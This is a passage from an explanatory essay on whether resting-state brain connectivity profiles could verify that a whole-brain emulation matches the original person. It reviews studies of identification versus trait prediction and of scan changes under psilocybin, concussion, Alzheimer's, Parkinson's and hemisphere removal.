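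Part of the weakness therefore comes from the measurements, and better measurements will raise the figures. The benefit to an emulation project would be limited, though, because ten hours of scanning makes one person's profile precise, but the model that predicts a trait from that profile is still fitted to other people's scans and tests.

### Edges that identify and edges that predict

Mantwill and colleagues tested whether the connections that tell people apart also reveal their traits. They used data from 339 unrelated adults aged 22 to 35 in the Human Connectome Project, who were scanned at rest for about half an hour on each of two days. Using connections among 268 brain regions, they identified 328 people (96.8 per cent) when matching one day's scans to the other's, and 330 (97.3 per cent) when matching in reverse. Their predictions were better than chance on 12 of 30 measures, including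 fluid intelligence, for which predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.22.

At first the results looked like Finn's. Among edges inside a single network, those in the medial frontal and frontoparietal networks were prominent both in identifying people and in predicting fluid intelligence. Then they took the 1 per cent of individual edges that did most to separate people, 358 in all, and counted how many the predictive model also chose consistently.

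| Measure | Predictive edges | Also among the 358 identifying edges | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 185 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Language comprehension | 140 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reading | 133 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Grip strength | 785 | 1 | 6.6 |

The overlap did not exceed chance for any of the 12 measures. This test alone could miss a modest overlap. For fluid intelligence, 0.7 shared edges were expected by chance, and a significant result would have required about three, or four times as many. The grip result is more informative because several shared edges were expected and only one was found.

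In a second test that avoids this problem, Mantwill and colleagues built the predictive model from the identifying edges instead of selecting edges by their link to the trait. The model failed, with predicted and real scores correlating at −0.19 for fluid intelligence (p = 0.069), −0.04 for grip strength and 0.03 for vocabulary. A negative correlation need not be meaningful, since a model without real information tends to produce one. Leaving a group of high scorers out of training lowers the average the model learns, so it predicts low scores for them.

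Across the eight networks and the connections between them, pairs of networks that held many identifying edges did not hold more predictive edges than other pairs. The correlations across pairs were −0.08 for fluid intelligence, −0.15 for language comprehension and −0.39 for grip strength. The results held up with three other parcellations and a different prediction method.

Their explanation is that identification and prediction depend on different kinds of variation. Of the 358 identifying edges, 122 were also among the 358 edges that varied most between people, compared with about four expected by chance. The predictive edges varied less between people. Identification can use any stable difference, even in the folding of the cortex, but prediction can use only differences that rise or fall with the trait.

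The title's conclusion that identification and prediction rest on distinct systems applies to the edges that contribute most to each. Byrge and Kennedy found that almost every edge separates people a little, so the predictive edges must carry some identifying information too. All 339 participants were young and healthy, and they came from the same project as the participants in Finn's study and most of the other intelligence studies above. The many analyses of that project's scans and tests do not independently confirm one another.

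The 185 edges that predicted fluid intelligence make up 0.5 per cent of the profile. Replacing all of them in an otherwise perfect emulation would lower its similarity to the original only from 0.80 to about 0.796. An error in the edges that identify the person could lower the score far more, yet have no known connection with how the person thinks.

### Unique and meaningful

By 2021, Finn was warning against assuming the link that her own study had suggested. She and Rosenberg compare a purely distinctive profile to a bar code, which identifies an item without describing it. Conversely, an algorithm might confuse two people whose profiles are very similar because they share the same mood.

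Byrge and Kennedy survey mixed evidence on whether profiles that identify people also predict their traits. Amico and Goñi found that improving identification also improved the prediction of behaviour, but Noble and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of only 0.05 between an edge's reliability and its relevance to fluid intelligence. Byrge and Kennedy's own later work points the same way as Noble's, since they could tell from a profile who someone was and which task they were doing, but not whether they had autism.

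Ghaffari and colleagues found a partial exception. They scanned 55 people aged 65 to 87 in two sessions, one with a listening task and one with a visual task, and identified all of them. The region with the most identifying edges was in the right caudate, which helps to control movement. An edge involving the right caudate was also among the five that predicted grip strength in both sessions. But the participants had to squeeze a handle on every trial of both tasks, which probably made movement-related regions unusually distinctive. The two analyses also shared only a region, a looser overlap than the shared edges Mantwill and colleagues looked for.

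Thiele and colleagues tested whether networks that vary more between people predict intelligence better. They found a trend in that direction, but it was not significant for most scanning conditions. Identifying and predictive information seem to overlap somewhat at the level of whole networks and very little among the strongest edges.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

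Even with a perfect map from profiles to traits, examiners would not know what a change in one person's profile meant, because all the models above learn from differences between people. Finn and Rosenberg imagine scanning thousands of people hundreds of times each, perfectly identifying each person and perfectly predicting who has the better working memory. They point out that this still would not show whether a person's profile changed with their memory from one trial to the next, or as their memory improved with training.

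A relationship that holds across people can run in the opposite direction within one person. Skilled typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people, speed goes with fewer errors. But when one typist speeds up, they make more errors. An examiner who knew only the comparison between people would wrongly expect a typist who sped up to become more accurate.

Suppose the emulation's kept edges add up to 0.1 less than the person's. The invented line from earlier, score = 5 + 10 · S, would then put the emulation one point lower on the reasoning test. That assumes the slope of 10, estimated across hundreds of strangers, also describes what happens when S changes in one brain, which the method doesn't test. The edges might differ between clever and less clever people because of something else, such as sleep or schooling, and an emulation could then have the wrong S and reason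 just as well as the person.

Very stable features, like those that identify infants as they grow, are even less useful for tracking changes in one person. Finn and Rosenberg give the example of an algorithm that matched structural scans of the same person taken up to 11 years apart.

Values are the hardest case. If an emulation's profile moved towards the average profile of people who score high on openness, the cause could be wrong blood-flow settings or a missing body. Even if the shift came from the simulated neurons, it would be weak evidence that the emulation was more open than the original person, because connectivity explains only a few per cent of the variation in openness between people. A shifted profile is a reason to ask the emulation, and people who knew the person, many more questions about what the emulation cares about, but it cannot yet show that its values have changed.

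A map for one person would need repeated scans of that person with their behaviour measured each time, as Finn and Rosenberg recommend for research on changing mental states. The baseline sessions could provide a little of this data for attention or alertness, which vary from day to day. With ten sessions, though, an edge's correlation with the person's attention would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of edges. This method cannot map convictions, because a healthy adult's moral and political views barely change in five weeks, which leaves almost no variation to relate to connectivity.

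## What scans show in people whose brains are known to have changed

Drugs, injuries and diseases can cause known changes in living people's brains, so they offer a way to test whether scans detect changes that ordinary tests miss. Examiners cannot yet do the equivalent with an emulation, which would mean damaging it in a known way and checking whether its connectivity profile changes. An ideal study of living people would scan each person and test their behaviour before and after the change. Such studies are rare because researchers seldom know in advance who will fall ill. Most studies compare patients with healthy people instead.

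### Psilocybin, measured against each person's own scans

A drug avoids this difficulty because the researchers choose the day it acts. Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, gave seven healthy adults 25 mg of psilocybin, the compound that makes some mushrooms hallucinogenic. On another day the same people took methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant that raised their heart rate about as much as psilocybin did. Each had about 18 scanning visits before, between and after the doses, and most visits included two 15-minute resting scans. One participant could not tolerate the scanner on psilocybin, so the results cover six people. Four of them took psilocybin again 6 to 12 months later.

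Siegel and colleagues measured change as the Euclidean distance between two profiles, the square root of the summed squared differences between their edges. Unlike a correlation, this distance reflects a rise of the same amount in every edge from one profile to the other. The table gives each distance as a multiple of the typical distance between profiles from two ordinary days.

| Scan compared with the person's own baseline | Distance |
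|---|---|
| Another ordinary day | 1 |
| On methylphenidate | 1.10 |
| During a task | 1.22 |
| With a lot of head movement | 1.29 |
| On psilocybin | 3.52 |
| In the three weeks after psilocybin | 1.05 |
| Somebody else's scan | 3.53 |

On psilocybin, a participant's profile was as far from their own baseline as another person's was, so this distance alone could not rule out that the scan came from someone else. The researchers also arranged all the scans by similarity without using labels. The main dimension of difference separated the psilocybin scans from the rest, except those from one session in which the participant vomited half an hour after taking the drug.

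Scans changed more in sessions where participants reported stronger experiences. Participants rated feelings such as losing their usual sense of time and space on a 30-item questionnaire, and the scans' distance from baseline explained 81 per cent of the variance in the ratings across 16 drug sessions. Six of those sessions used methylphenidate, which presumably produced small changes and low ratings, so the figure probably overstates how well a scan can rank psilocybin experiences by strength.

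A simple test of behaviour could have missed these changes. In the scanner, participants judged whether a picture matched a spoken phrase, and on the drugs they were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Their profiles were also closer to normal during this task than at rest. Examiners who recorded an emulation only during an easy task would be less likely to notice an altered state from either the scan or the answers.

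When the drug wore off, the whole-brain distance returned almost to normal, but one local change persisted. The front of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, is functionally connected to the default mode network, a set of regions that are active during inward-focused thought. That connection averaged 0.180 before psilocybin and 0.163 in the three weeks after it, a fall of about 9 per cent. The whole-brain distance of 1.05 barely reflected this fall, as expected for a change confined to a few edges. It is unclear whether the participants' behaviour changed too. Siegel and colleagues had planned to measure personality change with a questionnaire but dropped the plan because they had too few participants to detect it.

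Sleep deprivation would be a more ordinary test of the same kind, since a night without sleep temporarily impairs attention. The person to be emulated could have one extra scanning session after such a night. Alertness may shift the profile only a little, as methylphenidate moved it by just 1.10, mostly in regions that already vary from day to day. But sleep loss lowers alertness instead of raising it, and could well shift the profile more.

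### Concussion after the symptoms have gone

Doctors usually let an athlete return to play after a concussion once the symptoms have gone and do not return during exercise. Churchill, Hutchison and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroimaging of sport concussion*, scanned 27 university athletes within a week of a concussion and again when doctors had cleared them to play, a median of 18 days after the injury. The researchers compared these athletes with 27 uninjured athletes on global functional connectivity, roughly how strongly each part of the brain is connected with all the others.

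The injured athletes' connectivity was higher than the controls' by 0.031 in the first week and by 0.033 at clearance. Over the same period their median number of symptoms fell from five to zero. Their scores for memory, concentration and balance were near the maximum throughout, so these tests could show little of either the injury or the recovery.

This difference between groups is too small to identify individual injured athletes. The standard error at clearance was 0.0073, which implies that scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.027. The groups therefore differed by about 1.2 standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about 27 per cent of each group. The true error rate is probably higher, because Churchill and colleagues averaged over the regions where the groups differed most.

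The groups may also have differed before the injury. Nine of the injured athletes played rugby and four played volleyball, while two of the controls played rugby and ten played volleyball. The injured athletes had a median of one earlier concussion, and the controls had a median of zero. Changes within the injured athletes give some support to the idea that the scans reflected the injury. Between their two scans, connectivity in regions that mostly control movement tended to fall in athletes who recovered within a month and to rise in those who took longer. Recovery time explained 28 per cent of the variance in this change, though the confidence interval ran from 3 to 63 per cent.

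*Functional Connectivity Is Altered in Concussed Adolescent Athletes Despite Medical Clearance* (Newsome, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar finding in younger athletes. The review *Role of task-based functional MRI in the assessment of sports-related concussion* describes differences in task-related brain activity that outlast the symptoms and, in some cases, were seen two months after the injury. But none of the studies it covers established that the activity patterns were related to recovery.

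Studies disagree on the direction of the change. According to another review, *Multimodal brain imaging of mild traumatic brain injuries in athletes*, Militana and colleagues (2016) found raised connectivity within the default mode network in a study of 18 adults, while Pinky and colleagues (2022) found weaker connections between the caudate and two other deep structures in a study of 65 adolescent ice hockey players. Some of the gap between scans and behaviour may also come from crude tests of behaviour. In *Patterns of Change in Functional Connectivity and Motor Performance Are Different*, Amin, Nebel and colleagues (2025) followed young people who had recently recovered from a concussion and found unusual patterns of change in both their motor performance and their connectivity.

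### Athletes scanned before the season

The closest existing parallel to checking an emulation against an earlier scan is a study of high-school American football players. Fitzgerald, Bari and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal changes in resting state fMRI brain self-similarity*, scanned 42 players, none with symptoms of concussion, before the season, twice during it and once after it, for about ten minutes each time. They correlated each player's later profiles with his pre-season profile, and used sensors behind the ear to record blows to the head in every practice and game.

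The players' similarity to their own pre-season scans fell later in the season and seemed to recover after the contact season. Similarity was correlated with a player's accumulated blows, which makes noise a less likely explanation for the fall. Fourteen athletes from non-collision sports, scanned twice 5 to 10 weeks apart, showed how much profiles vary without such blows.

To decide how low a single player's score had to be to cause alarm, Fitzgerald and colleagues correlated the control athletes' profiles with one another. They set the floor at the mean of those scores plus 1.96 standard deviations, the top of the range containing 95 per cent of them. A player below the floor resembled his pre-season self no more than he might resemble a stranger. An emulation would need a much stricter standard. For the invented person P, a floor set this way would be about 0.55, well below the limit of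 0.74 based on P's own variation.

Comparing people with their own earlier scans can also give different answers from comparing them with a group. For *Baseline vs. cross-sectional MRI of concussion*, Churchill, Hutchison and colleagues (2020) scanned 123 university athletes before their season. They rescanned the twelve who later had a concussion, first while they had symptoms and again when they were cleared to play. To find abnormal tissue, they compared the injured athletes' scans with uninjured athletes' scans, and separately compared each injured athlete's change since the pre-season scan with the change in 44 uninjured athletes.

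The two methods mostly flagged different places. Of all the tissue that either method flagged, the share flagged by both was typically 0.7 and 2 per cent for two measures of white matter, the brain's wiring, and 12 per cent for blood flow. The group method also flagged tissue as "abnormal" in scans from before the injury, and the amount was not significantly smaller than afterwards. These were false alarms, and the researchers could recognise them only because they had the earlier scans. The study was small, with 12 people, and it did not measure connectivity, so applying its results to connectivity profiles is an inference.

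### Alzheimer's disease

Stampacchia, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprints of brain disease*, studied 126 older people from a Geneva cohort and a large American project. Fifty-six were healthy, 53 had mild cognitive impairment and 17 had dementia. The researchers split each person's resting scan in half, matched the halves within each group, and identified everyone correctly, including all the patients with dementia.

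| American cohort | People | Average test score (out of 30) | Similarity between a person's two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40 | 29.2 | 0.73 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 21 | 27.2 | 0.70 |
| Dementia | 11 | 21.6 | 0.71 |

The Mini-Mental State Examination is a short test of memory, orientation and language. In Geneva, the similarity between halves averaged 0.60 in all three groups, so the average did not distinguish people with dementia from the others.

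But both halves of the scan come from the same few minutes, after the illness began. Matching them shows that the profile of someone with Alzheimer's disease is stable within a session. It doesn't show how far the profile has moved from the same person's profile ten years earlier. An emulation of someone else's brain would presumably pass the same test, since the two halves of its scan would resemble each other too. The groups were also small. With six dementia patients in Geneva and 16 healthy people, a true difference in similarity of less than about 0.07 would have failed to reach significance more often than not.

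Patients' connectivity profiles resembled one another less than healthy people's did. The difference was significant for mild impairment in the Geneva cohort and for dementia in the American cohort. This would tend to raise differential identifiability, so a sicker brain can have a more distinctive profile.

The edges that best distinguished people also changed. Stampacchia and colleagues counted the edges whose reliability (ICC) was above 0.6 in both cohorts. They found slightly fewer in mild impairment than in health, but the number more than doubled in dementia, with many of the additional edges running between networks. They suggest that connections may become unhealthily stable, leaving the brain less able to switch between states. But the ICC also rises when people differ more from one another, even if nobody becomes more stable. For example, if the variance within people stays at 1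 while the variance between them grows from 1 to 2, the ICC goes from 0.50 to 0.67. The patients did differ more from one another, so this simpler explanation may account for some of the additional edges.

There is evidence from separate visits for a different kind of scan, which shows amyloid and tau, the two proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease. *Mapping individual molecular connectomes in Alzheimer's disease* used maps built from these deposits to match people between a first visit and a follow-up, with 93 to 100 per cent accuracy in every diagnostic group. But the deposits are part of the disease, and a person could still be recognisable by them after losing a great deal of memory between the two visits.

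### Parkinson's disease and minor hallucinations

Up to 40 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease have minor hallucinations, such as feeling that someone is in the room or seeming to see something pass at the edge of vision. These often come early and can precede cognitive decline. Stampacchia, Bernasconi and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific functional networks track early cognitive alterations and minor hallucinations*, compared 18 patients who had minor hallucinations with 14 who did not and with 31 healthy people. They again matched halves of one scan, each about three minutes long.

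Identification was perfect in all three groups, and the similarity between the two halves of a patient's scan was 0.68 with hallucinations and 0.67 without. The two patient groups also did about equally well on cognitive tests of planning, attention and similar skills, averaging 63 and 64 out of 104. Neither the usual fingerprinting scores nor the cognitive tests separated the patients with hallucinations from the other patients. The researchers told them apart by interviewing the patients about what they experienced.

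The scans differed in which edges were stable. Edges within the default mode network, and between it and several other networks, were less stable in patients with hallucinations than in patients without them, while edges involving the cerebellum and the frontoparietal network were more stable. Ielo and colleagues studied Parkinson's patients with normal scores on a cognitive screening test, and many of the edges that were less stable in these patients than in healthy people also involved the default mode network. That agreement is encouraging, although the samples are small and the two studies made different comparisons.

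The statistics are less convincing. To decide whether two networks differed, the 2026 study counted how many of the edges between them were more stable in one group than in the other, treating each edge as separate evidence. Edges that share a region tend to change together, so this probably overstates the certainty. The study also measured stability with the ICC, which has the weakness described above.

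The study's link with behaviour is tentative too. The researchers took the 0.1 per cent of edges whose stability differed most between the patient groups and related their strength to the patients' test scores. In the patients with hallucinations, stronger connectivity went with worse planning and attention. The model, which also included age, education and length of illness, explained 64 per cent of the variance, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.059). If the result holds up, the scans reflected subtle differences in thinking among people whose group average looked normal. It would not show that any one patient had changed, because each patient had only one scan.

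### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere, usually to stop severe epilepsy, and many patients live fairly ordinary lives afterward. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, studied a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after he had this operation following a massive stroke. Compared with 20 healthy people, his remaining hemisphere had stronger connectivity between networks for all seven networks they examined.

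A standard profile could hardly be compared with an earlier one in such a case. If 134 of 268 regions are gone, only 8,911 of the 35,778 edges remain, about 25 per cent. Byrge and Kennedy needed far fewer to identify healthy people, so a person might still match their own earlier scan on the remaining edges if those had not shifted too much. The man's raised connectivity suggests that they do shift, but his case report compares him with other people, so it cannot show how much of the difference the operation caused.

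Reorganisation makes the result harder to interpret. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) examined the brain networks involved in understanding other people, which normally include matching regions on both sides, in people with one intact hemisphere. If one hemisphere can take over, a large difference in the scans need not mean a comparable loss of ability. It would be risky to count on this for an emulation, since a living brain has years to adapt and an emulation examined straight after the upload has had no time.

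Two other patients show the opposite problem. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, surgeons had disconnected the right hemisphere from the rest of the brain but left it in place with its blood supply. Blood flow in it was 37 per cent of the healthy average in one patient and 76 per cent in the other, and it had no functional connectivity with the left side. Yet its activity still formed the usual networks, including the default mode and frontoparietal networks and those for hearing, movement and sight. The researchers concluded that the isolated hemisphere had a lower level of consciousness. A normal-looking layout of networks can therefore survive in tissue that no longer takes part in the person's behaviour. Scans from before the operation would be needed to tell whether the individual details of the profile also survived.

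### Scans set against behaviour

The table sorts these cases by whether scans and behavioural tests detected a change. "Own scans" means that researchers compared scans of the same person taken at different times, and "groups" means that they compared patients with other people.

| | Behaviour changed | Behaviour tested as normal, or no symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Scan changed | Psilocybin during the dose (own scans) | Football players late in the season (own scans); concussion at clearance (groups); stable edges in Parkinson's patients with hallucinations, judged by cognitive tests (groups); the high-functioning man with one hemisphere (one person against a group) |
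| Scan did not change | Whole-profile scores in Alzheimer's disease (groups); network layout in a disconnected hemisphere (two people against a group) | Ordinary days between doses (own scans) |

Some cases would move to a different cell of the table if the researchers had used another measure. Alzheimer's disease belongs in the bottom row if judged by identification accuracy, but in the top row if judged by which edges were stable. Psilocybin belongs in the left column because the participants described what they felt, but it would be in the right column if the only test had been matching pictures to phrases. The table omits the three weeks after psilocybin because nobody measured behaviour that could be compared with the weakened hippocampal connection.

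An emulation check depends on the top right cell, which holds the changes that don't show in behaviour. False alarms would also end up there. A raised connectivity score in a symptom-free athlete could be a hidden injury or a difference that was there before the blow, as in the 2020 concussion study. The football result is the strongest in this cell because it combines each player's own earlier scan with a count of the blows. To separate hidden injuries from false alarms, researchers would have to follow the athletes for years and see whether those with altered scans fared worse.

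The bottom right cell also cannot provide a false-alarm rate. Siegel and colleagues used ordinary days to define the distance of 1 against which they judged everything else, so those days cannot test how often a healthy person looks changed. Measuring that would require a second set of ordinary scans, kept out of the calculation of the normal range.

Rates of missed changes are even harder to estimate. Group comparisons help little because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. After concussion, for example, connectivity in the movement regions changed in opposite directions in people who recovered quickly and people who recovered slowly. Among the repeated-scan studies, only the one on psilocybin involved a change that was certain to have occurred. Even if the scans detected the drug's effect in all six people, they could still miss up to 39 per cent of such changes,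 at 95 per cent confidence. A small fault in a copy would also be far harder to detect than the effect of a high dose of a hallucinogen.

None of these studies provides a clear miss for the bottom left cell, which would require scans from before and after a marked change of character showing that the person's profile stayed within its own normal range. Planned brain surgery, for a tumour or epilepsy, would be a sensible place to look because the date is known in advance. Researchers could scan patients several times before the operation and again after they had healed, and ask relatives each time whether the patient still seemed like the same person.
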